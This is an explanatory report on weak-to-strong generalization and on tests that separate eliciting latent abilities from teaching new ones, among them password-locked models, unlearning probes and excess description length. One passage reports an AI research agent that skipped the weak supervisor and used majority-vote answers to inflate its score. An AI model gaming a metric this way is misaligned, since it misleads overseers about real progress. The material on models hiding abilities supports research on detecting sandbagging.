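# Does weak supervision teach strong models anything? Elicitation and learning in weak-to-strong experiments

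## The experiment and the two readings of its result

A large language model trained on the answers of a smaller, less accurate one often becomes more accurate than the smaller model. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check, such as a program a million lines long. Nobody could test that situation directly, so the researchers used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. The effect has two competing explanations. One is that the large model already had the ability and the training only brought it out. The other is that it also learned something from its supervisor.

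A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input text into probabilities for what comes next. Pretraining sets the weights by having the network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training afterwards that adjusts the weights on examples of a particular task. Each example has a label, the answer that training pushes the model towards whether or not it is right. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. When a pattern in the activations reliably tracks a fact about the input, such as whether a review is favourable, researchers say that the model represents that fact.

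### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues worked with models from the GPT-4 family. All had the same general architecture and pretraining data, but the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. For the main experiment they took 22 standard language datasets, covering science questions, ethics, sentiment and other subjects, and converted each to yes-or-no form. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer for the model to judge correct or incorrect. They balanced the test sets, so guessing scores 50%.

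To create the weak supervisor, the researchers split a dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using ground-truth labels (the correct answers). The model's predictions on the second half become the weak labels. The researchers use separate halves because a model can partly memorize the answers it trained on, and they need labels with the errors the small model makes on new examples. The weak labels are probabilities (0.8 for yes, for example), so they also show how confident the supervisor is.

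The researchers then fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half of the data using only the weak labels. They even decide when to stop training by measuring agreement with weak labels, so the student's training uses no ground-truth labels.

The last run trains a fresh copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. Its test accuracy, called the strong ceiling, serves as the point of comparison. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling intuitively as "everything the strong model knows". That description already leans towards the elicitation explanation, because training on thousands of correct answers might itself teach the model something.

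### Performance gap recovered

The three accuracies combine into one score, performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has covered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling model.

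On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues reported that GPT-4, fine-tuned on the labels of a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 (a model OpenAI released in 2019), typically recovered about half of the gap. That figure is loose, since elsewhere in the paper they give a median PGR of about 25% for their smallest supervisor paired with their largest student, which a modified training objective raised to nearly 80%. The direction of the effect was much more consistent than its size. Students beat their supervisors in virtually every pairing, though results were mixed on chess puzzles and poor on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

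These models are now old, but the design is still in use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, applied it to two small open models from the Qwen family. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. A team of nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days on the same problem. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and found no clear improvement.

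We can't tell from a high PGR where the gain came from. Suppose the task in the invented case is to spot sarcasm in product reviews. After pretraining, one student's activations already separate sarcastic reviews from sincere ones, but its yes-or-no answers are no better than chance because nothing in the input specifies what "yes" means. Fine-tuning fixes that, and accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. A second student has no such activations. It learns to detect sarcasm from the labels during fine-tuning, and because the supervisor's errors follow no pattern that is easy to fit, it becomes more accurate than the labels. Its accuracy also rises from 50% to 75%, so both students have a PGR of 0.75.

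Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting a latent capability from teaching an absent one. Both cases can start from the same zero-shot performance (accuracy with no worked examples and no training), and both can improve with more data, so accuracy alone does not cleanly separate them.

PGR can even rise without either. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the Qwen experiment, describes an agent that noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct. The agent skipped the weak supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers discovered this by looking at the method and disqualified the entry, but they could not have detected it from the score alone.

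### The elicitation hypothesis

The idea that a model might hold information it does not output comes from an earlier report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to encode the tampering somewhere in its computation, but it outputs only the footage, which looks fine. Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which a model has encoded but does not express in its default outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, saw the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

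Burns and colleagues apply the same idea to their own result. Their argument is brief, and it is easier to examine with its steps written out:

1. Pretraining has already given the strong student good representations of the tasks that matter. A model that can write complicated code should, intuitively, also represent whether the code follows the user's instructions.
2. A student that already represents a task needs nothing from its labels except an indication of which task is wanted.
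3. Labels with many errors can still give that indication.
4. Once fine-tuning has picked out the right concept, the student applies its own version of it, including on examples that the supervisor got wrong.

The supervisor therefore does not need to teach the student anything. The elicitation hypothesis is the stronger claim that the gains in these experiments do come from elicitation and not learning.

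Burns and colleagues state the claim about representations outright and leave the claim about error-ridden labels mostly implicit, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a supervisor with 60% accuracy labels 1,000 balanced yes-or-no examples. The correct concept matches about 600 of the labels, while an unrelated concept matches about 500, give or take 16 or so, a difference far too large to be chance. But the concept "what this supervisor would answer" matches all 1,000, so imitation fits the labels best. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, naive training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Christiano and colleagues had raised the same worry about human labels, that a model might learn to report what a person would believe. For elicitation to work, the correct concept has to be easier for the student to reach than the supervisor's mistakes are.

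The claim about code also needs testing. A model's ability to write working code is evidence that it represents something about what makes code work, but it may not have a usable judgement of other code, separate from the process of writing it. Burns and colleagues say only that it "should". A 2025 forum post with the same title as the OpenAI paper, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that if fine-tuning moves the student towards the nearest thing in its pretraining data, those data must already contain something close to the desired behaviour. The limit of the method would then be roughly the best performance found in those data, which in many fields means the best human performance.

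Most importantly, someone could accept all four steps and still hold that part of the measured gain came from information in the labels, because the argument is only that the supervisor need not teach the strong model, not that it didn't.

### The rival reading

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, conclude that elicitation plays an important part in the student's gains and that transfer from the supervisor adds to them. They start from the fact that two models can be equally accurate and still fail on different questions. The weak supervisor has been fine-tuned on correct answers for the task and the student has not, so the supervisor may well have what they call complementary knowledge, being right about things the student gets wrong. Training on the supervisor's labels can pass some of this knowledge to the student, which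 combines it with what it learned in pretraining.

Their averages, over 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks, show that the strong students had something to learn from their supervisors. Before training, the students scored 75.1% and the supervisors 79.2%, so the "weak" model was ahead at the start. Students trained on weak labels reached 82.5%, and students trained on correct answers reached 86.3%. PGR computed from these averages is about 0.46. That calculation leaves out the students' starting score of 75.1%, which is needed to measure how much the labels added.

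The forum post argues that a student can outperform its supervisor even if it learned only from that supervisor, and compares this to a student reading a textbook full of typos. If the reader considers only grammatical sentences, they can't learn the typos and come away with something close to the corrected book. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, formalize a similar idea for students that fit a linear function on top of fixed features. In the simplest version, such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express and filters out the rest. They give two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, only because the largest component of the supervisor's error lies outside what the student can represent in the first case but not in the second.

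In Li and Cai's setting, the features stand in for pretraining, but the student learns how to weigh them entirely from the supervisors' labels, and it can still outperform the supervisors. So a student outperforming its supervisor is not by itself evidence, as is commonly inferred, that the student already had the answers.

Some cases fall between the two readings, which makes the terms hard to apply. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) describes the process as eliciting latent knowledge. In its mathematical model, each input is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and the task depends on one direction in that space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a region of *s* dimensions that contains the right direction, but has not found the direction itself. Training on the weak model's outputs finds it, using a number of examples that grows roughly as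 *s*^1.5 and does not depend on *d*. With *d* = 10,000 and *s* = 100, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 1,000 examples, while a learner that had to search all *d* dimensions would need at least about 10,000. The weak model's errors limit how closely the strong model can match the direction.

Most of what the student had at the end came from pretraining, but some of it was new. Awano and Suzuki call the result elicitation, though under a strict definition some of it is learning. Their proof covers small two-layer networks and their experiments use synthetic data, so their results show that elicitation and learning can occur together, but not how common this is in large language models.

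### What would separate the readings

The usual score cannot show which reading is right. The most direct check is to test the student without any labels. If a well-chosen prompt alone makes it as accurate as weak-to-strong training does, the student had little left to learn from the labels. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the student may lack the ability or the prompt may be bad.

The two readings also differ in how much information the student should absorb during training. A student that only needs to find the right concept should absorb little and improve quickly, while one that is acquiring a new skill should have to absorb much more. Selection still takes some information, since picking one concept out of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits. Donoway and colleagues built their measure to quantify how much the student absorbs.

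The weak supervisor correctly answers some test questions that the large model gets wrong even after training on correct answers. If the rival reading is right and the student learns from its supervisor, the student trained on weak labels should do well on those questions. Elicitation would not easily explain that result, and the supervisor would be the most likely source of the answers.

Finally, researchers can test students on tasks that pretraining did not cover. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their language tasks are poorly suited to this, because the pretraining data very probably included similar questions, which may have made the students' abilities artificially easy to elicit. If a student learned nothing relevant in pretraining, the elicitation hypothesis predicts that weak labels will not lift it above its supervisor. A student that outperforms its supervisor under those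 conditions must have learned at least part of the skill from the labels.

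## Tests for telling elicitation from learning

Elicitation is training or prompting that makes a model use an ability it already has. Learning is training that gives a model a new ability or new information. It is hard to tell what a model already has, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that nothing has elicited it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, it is reasonable to ask the model to answer as a professional translator, but not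 to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because a model that knew no French could then translate the words.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Without those limits, the set would include almost everything, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any sequence of words, including correct proofs of theorems far beyond its ability. They count training as elicitation if it changes how likely the behaviours in the set are, and as capability creation, which this report calls learning, if it adds new behaviours to the set.

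Accuracy before and after training cannot distinguish elicitation from learning, as with the two students in the sarcasm example. Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a hidden ability by training them to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, such a model scores about as badly as one that cannot do the task.

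### Sampling the untrained model

One alternative is to check whether the untrained model already gets the answer right occasionally. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% with one attempt, 63% with 100 and 92% with 256. So a model can fail almost every attempt and still be able to produce the solution.

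Training can turn such rare successes into very large gains. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting from the base model, which is the model before this training. Li and Liu work from the ideal solution to that trade-off:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

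Here p₀ is the base model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct solution starts at 1% and earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the correct solution by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 99.6%. The benchmark score would jump even though the model could already produce the correct solution. If the solution had started at one in a billion, the same multiplication would raise it only to about 0.002%. In practice, the model would probably never produce it during training, so it would never earn the reward.

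Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that most reinforcement learning on checkable problems is of this kind. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models were ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. These are their results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics problems kept out of training:

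| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also compared which problems each model could solve. Out of 30 questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. At large *k*, the finding that training fails to raise pass@*k* is more consistent than the finding that training lowers it. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three very slightly raised pass@256 on the same held-out problems.

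Training on another model's output had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on long worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and found that its pass@k was higher than the base model's at both small and large *k*. So examples from a teacher can extend what a student can do. But a weak supervisor is a much poorer teacher, and it typically supplies one label per question with no working.

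The main objection to pass@k is that it rewards guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The base model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each, but picking at random from the 30 answers would solve about 99% of them within 128 attempts. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, where ten coin flips include the right answer 99.9% of the time. Most weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no questions, so pass@k is not a useful test for them.

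Lucky guessing probably does not explain the result on mathematics. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 competition problems. The pattern also held in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. They averaged it over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. At τ = 0.2, the base model solved 14.9% and the best of the trained models solved 33.6%. At τ = 0.8, the figures were 1.1% and 23.3%. Training had clearly made the models more reliable, but someone who thinks of reinforcement learning as elicitation would expect that too. Cover@τ also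 doesn't help with yes-or-no questions. A model that answers "yes" to everything is right every time on half of a balanced test, so it scores 50% at any threshold.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports training that raised pass@256 as well as pass@1 in base models from three families. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model can solve, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This fits Li and Liu's view that reward can expand what a model can do when something else, such as search, tools or outside information, supplies attempts that the model would not have made on its own.

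Sampling can also miss an ability that a model certainly has. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model's mathematical ability behind a password, and without the password it imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics. Reinforcement learning worked poorly because there were few good attempts to reward. Training on good worked examples restored almost all of the ability.

### Training on unrelated facts

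A second test comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only stops the model from expressing it. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event took place doesn't help anyone date another, so if accuracy recovers on the facts left out of retraining, those facts must still have been in the weights.

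Deeb and Roger ran this test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three unlearning methods, retraining on 628 questions and testing on 157. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned model recovered to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. As a control, they invented people and birth years, then retrained a model that had never seen them on some of the birth years. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the retraining itself taught little of the missing information. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, likewise found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the knowledge that two unlearning methods had suppressed.

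A positive result is strong evidence for elicitation, but a negative one is ambiguous. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays and then applied unlearning, retraining recovered less than 35% after two of the three methods. Unlearning may have removed the information, or it may have suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, so that restoring some facts did nothing for the others. They tested one difficult case by training a model to suppress some birthdays while still answering questions about others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays had fallen to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They say the test could still fail if a method suppressed every fact separately.

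Skills are a bigger problem, because the test needs items with nothing in common, and items that draw on the same skill have that skill in common. Deeb and Roger give coding as an ability that they could not split into unrelated items. The same goes for judging whether a review is favourable, since a student trained on half of the reviews ought to improve on the other half whether or not it already had the concept. The test could therefore be used on weak-to-strong datasets of separate facts, but not on most of the others.

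### Planted abilities

Password-locked models let researchers try both of these tests on a model whose hidden abilities they already know, which would make the tests easier to trust. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, explaining bugs in code, and a toy task with chains of simple functions. A model's score with the password shows what it can do, and its score without the password is the starting point. The researchers then tried to close the gap between the two scores without the password.

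For tasks with long answers, a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so this has to be elicitation. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one carries so little information. Examples from one subject often unlocked performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

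Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers written by Llama-7B, a weaker, early open model. This is close to a weak-to-strong experiment with a known answer. The locked models became more accurate than Llama-7B but stayed below the level they reached with the password, often far below it, even after many examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked models probably surpassed Llama-7B because its mistakes were too hard to copy exactly.

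This is good evidence that a weak supervisor can elicit an ability the student is known to have. It also shows that elicitation may be incomplete, so a student that falls short of its ceiling doesn't necessarily lack the knowledge. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment comes from elicitation, because Llama-7B's answers could also have taught the student something.

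On two of four tasks, accuracy rose slightly even when the researchers trained a locked model on answers from the weak model it was already imitating. They regard this as a side effect of how they installed the locks, and too small to explain much of the improvement from good examples. Still, it suggests that some locks weaken under almost any training. In the toy task, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it through fine-tuning.

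In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to recover by using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activations behind a chosen behaviour. They tested these circuit-broken models alongside ordinary password-locked ones. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering (adjusting the activations as the model runs) did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability, so a researcher who used only prompting would have concluded that they could not write the code.

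Greenblatt and colleagues specifically trained their models to do the tasks well before locking them, which probably made the good behaviour easier to bring out. An ability picked up in passing during pretraining might take far more examples. These experiments also lack a control in which a model known not to have the ability gets exactly the same training. Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays are a control of that kind. Without one, it is hard to say how many examples are too many for a gain to count as elicitation.

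### Combining two skills

Suppose a model can apply a function *f* and a function *g*, but fails when asked for *f*(*g*(*x*)). After some training it succeeds. Before the training, it lacked only the ability to combine the two functions.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests separately measuring how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each step when someone else combines the steps. If both are high, training only has to amplify what the model already does. If the model can do the steps but almost never produces a complete solution, the obstacle is combining them. If it can't do the steps either, it has to learn them first.

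Experiments have given mixed results on whether reinforcement learning can overcome the second obstacle. Yuan and colleagues (2025), as Qu describes their work, taught models individual functions, withheld the combinations, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach the combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems, but not at all if it hadn't, even though the model had every separate skill.

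Qu's own experiments, on synthetic tasks with three small language models, suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps was enough for models to produce complete solutions occasionally, and reinforcement learning could build on those. The two earlier experiments may have reached different results simply because their models differed in how often they produced a complete solution by chance.

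Once a model has begun to combine skills, it can often handle combinations it did not practise. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of chained problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a four-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a thirty-billion-parameter one. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), models fine-tuned on texts that each combined up to three language skills got better at combining four or five skills, including skills left out of the training texts. The paper attributes this to a "meta-skill" of combining.

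In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed models as they trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses a given set of numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles whose calculations had structures absent from training. They mastered calculations that split evenly into two halves before those with one long chain of dependent steps, and they remained unreliable on some of the chains. This gradual, uneven progress seems to fit learning better than elicitation of a fully formed ability, although some hidden abilities may just be harder to elicit than others.

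*OMEGA* (2025), which used generated mathematics problems, found that reinforcement learning could greatly improve single skills. On one kind of geometry problem, a model's accuracy started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 percentage points. But models learned to combine two skills only when the skills were conceptually close, and accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

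The tests do not agree about whether a model that comes to solve *f*(*g*(*x*)) has learned anything:

- **Sampling:** If the base model never produced a correct combination in, say, 256 attempts, the gain counts as learning. If it did so even occasionally, the gain counts as elicitation.
- **Unrelated items:** The test gives no verdict. All of the combined problems have the act of combining in common, so improvement on untrained pairs may only mean that what the model learned generalizes.
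- **Planted abilities:** The researchers know that they installed *f* and *g* and never trained the combination, so the gain counts as learning.
- **A reasonable prompt:** The model may succeed if the prompt tells it to work out *g* first, write down the result and then apply *f*. If that is a fair instruction, the model possessed the ability all along. If it supplies the missing skill, as the dictionary did for French, the model had to learn it.

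The last disagreement is about what to count as help, and no further experiment on the model would settle it.

### Relative to a method and a budget

Even with sampling, which looks like the most objective of these tests, the result depends on how many attempts the researcher makes. Qu points out that a solution which appears once in five attempts and one which appears once in 100,000 both count as already present, though they pose very different problems for training. A researcher who samples a model 256 times has only about a 0.3% chance of finding the rarer solution and would almost certainly call the ability absent, while one who samples the same model a million times would almost certainly find it. The result also depends on the method, since prompting revealed no coding ability in the circuit-broken models, but they could write code after fine-tuning.

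So there is no sharp line between elicitation and learning. Li and Liu accept this for accessible support, which they define relative to a particular base model, way of sampling, measure of success and budget. Saying that weak labels elicited an ability is still meaningful, provided we specify what else could have elicited it and how much data or effort that would have taken. A student that would have done just as well after five correct examples had nearly all of the ability beforehand. It is harder to say this of a student that improves only after thousands of labels and whose improvement no prompt can match. The amount of data needed can also be expressed as bits of information taken from the labels, which Donoway and colleagues set out to measure.

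## Measuring how much information fine-tuning adds

Donoway and colleagues measure how many bits of information a model takes from its training labels, a quantity they call excess description length (EDL). Elicitation should take only a few bits, far fewer than learning.

### From loss to bits

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted each label. The loss here is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label, and its unit is the bit. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the label a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits at 90%, and 3.3 bits at 10%.

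Loss also has a meaning in data compression. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more likely messages. The ideal length is the negative logarithm of the message's probability, so the loss on a label is the number of bits needed to send that label to someone who has the same model.

Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a pretrained model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Both have the training inputs, but only Alice has the labels.

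1. Alice encodes the first label using the model's current prediction and sends it to Bob.
2. Bob decodes the label using the same prediction.
3. Both train their copies on that example, so the copies stay identical.
4. They do the same with the next label, which should cost less to send if the model has improved.

At the end, Bob has the fine-tuned model, although Alice never sent him any weights. The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the model's losses on the labels, each measured just before the model trained on that label.

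Not all of those bits went into the model. Even the final model can't predict new labels perfectly, and its average loss on test examples shows how many bits each label still costs. EDL subtracts this remaining cost from every label:

EDL = sum over examples of (loss just before the model trains on the example − final model's average test loss)

If training makes several passes over the data, only the losses from the first pass are added to the sum, because Bob already has all the labels by the end of it. Later passes can still change the result by lowering the final test loss.

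Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two models on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Both start out guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and end with a loss of 0.2 bits. The first model's loss stays at 1 bit for the first five examples, then drops to 0.2. Its loss on each of those five labels is 0.8 bits above its final loss, and the other 995 labels add no excess, so EDL is 5 × 0.8 = 4 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples. Its excess averages 0.4 bits per label, so EDL is 400 bits. The two final models can have the same accuracy, which would be 97% if, for example, both were always 97% sure of their answers and were right that often.

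Stopping the same two runs earlier gives these figures:

| Training examples | EDL, sudden drop | Per example | EDL, steady fall | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 bits | 0.4 | 0.04 bits | 0.004 |
| 100 | 4 bits | 0.04 | 4 bits | 0.04 |
| 500 | 4 bits | 0.008 | 100 bits | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4 bits | 0.004 | 400 bits | 0.4 |

At 100 examples, both models have absorbed 4 bits, but the first has a loss of 0.2 and the second 0.92. The total therefore means little until we compare it with the resulting improvement. The trend in EDL per example is more informative. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall as the dataset grows when training elicits an ability, and to rise for a while when training teaches one.

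### Simplified cases

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show what makes EDL large or small. Each model is meant to illustrate a single effect, since real training mixes all these effects.

The simplest case has random labels. A network can memorize them, but this does not help it predict new ones. If it starts by giving both answers equal probability and still does so on new inputs, each of *n* yes-or-no labels takes 1 bit to send, and the final model would still need 1 bit for each new label. EDL is then *n* − *n* = 0, however long the training lasted, which makes random labels a useful check on real measurements.

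In another toy model, the learner must work out which of 1,024 equally likely rules applies. If half of the remaining rules predict "yes" for each new question, each label takes 1 bit to encode and eliminates half of them, so ten labels identify the rule and EDL is 10 bits. But suppose only one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes" for the first question, and the label is "yes". The learner gave that label a probability of 1/1,024, so the label takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the rule by itself.

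The paper gives two limits on how much one such label can add to EDL. One is the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which is 1 bit for yes-or-no questions. The other is the logarithm of the number of rules. The calculation above shows that a sufficiently surprising label can reach the second limit, but such labels are rare. With these rules, the label would be "no" 1,023 times out of 1,024 and would provide almost no information. When each possible label is weighted by the probability the learner gives it, a yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit on average.

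A pretrained model may have far fewer than 1,024 candidates to choose from. If asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might reasonably give the number, describe the question as simple addition, or give another expression with the same value. One worked example can show which kind of reply the user wants. The model's answers then improve on every similar question, though the model learned no arithmetic from the example.

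A model that has to learn many separate things behaves differently. Suppose a task involves *K* concepts, each training example illustrates one of them at random, and a single example of a concept lowers the loss on that concept by Δ bits. Donoway and colleagues derive the expected EDL per example after *n* examples:

EDL / *n* = (*K*Δ / *n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)]

With 100 concepts and Δ = 1, this gives about 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, a peak of 0.30 after 179, and 0.10 after 1,000. The total levels off at 100 bits, one for each concept. The bits per example start low because a model that has seen only a few concepts still does badly on most test questions. Its loss on new labels is high, but the final model's loss on them would be almost as high, so few of the bits count as absorbed.

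When a model has to learn both how to format its answers and how to get them right, EDL per example can drop and then rise again. The format is usually much easier to learn, and once the model has learned it, further examples add little until the ability begins to develop. A researcher with a small dataset might see only the drop and mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

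### Experiments on language models

The companion study, *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested these ideas on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which has 1 billion. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of its maximum performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

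The finding that latent abilities have low EDL would be circular if we used EDL to decide which abilities were latent. The most useful experiment avoids this by controlling what the model knows beforehand. The researchers trained a model on a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on the target task. Donoway and colleagues report that the earlier training changed the task's pattern from teaching to elicitation. EDL per example now fell as the dataset grew, instead of rising. The information thresholds described below fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. In a separate control, randomly shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

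This is direct evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge, because EDL changed when the researchers changed what the model already knew. But as with the password-locked models, someone had deliberately trained the ability into the model, which may have made it easier to bring out.

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. LoRA and similar methods start to do worse than fine-tuning the whole model once they absorb more than a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. Donoway and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. With 10,000 trainable parameters, that would be 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and more than 10,000 for teaching.

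Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The threshold for teaching is of the same order, which is consistent with the added parameters filling up with new information. The elicitation threshold of 0.01 bits per parameter is harder to explain as a storage limit, because the same parameters should hold the same number of bits in both cases. Something else must be limiting LoRA during elicitation, and Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of both thresholds as an open question.

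### Training only a few parameters

Researchers can also limit the information fine-tuning adds by training very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. This gap starts from the model's own performance before fine-tuning, whereas the gap in PGR starts from the supervisor's.

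Anyone who has the pretrained model and knows which parameters the researchers picked needs only the new values of those parameters to rebuild the tuned model. At 32 bits per value, 100 values contain at most 3,200 bits, and probably far fewer that matter. Ten thousand could contain up to 320,000 bits, so closing the second half of the gap may take much more information than closing the first. The study describes the parameter counts as upper bounds on the minimum, since a better choice of parameters might reduce the number needed.

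An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed. The relation held across task formats, subject areas, and model sizes and families, including models trained to reason at length. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) found that training a random selection of parameters was competitive with LoRA when the number of trainable parameters was similar, and concluded that the number matters more than the particular structure.

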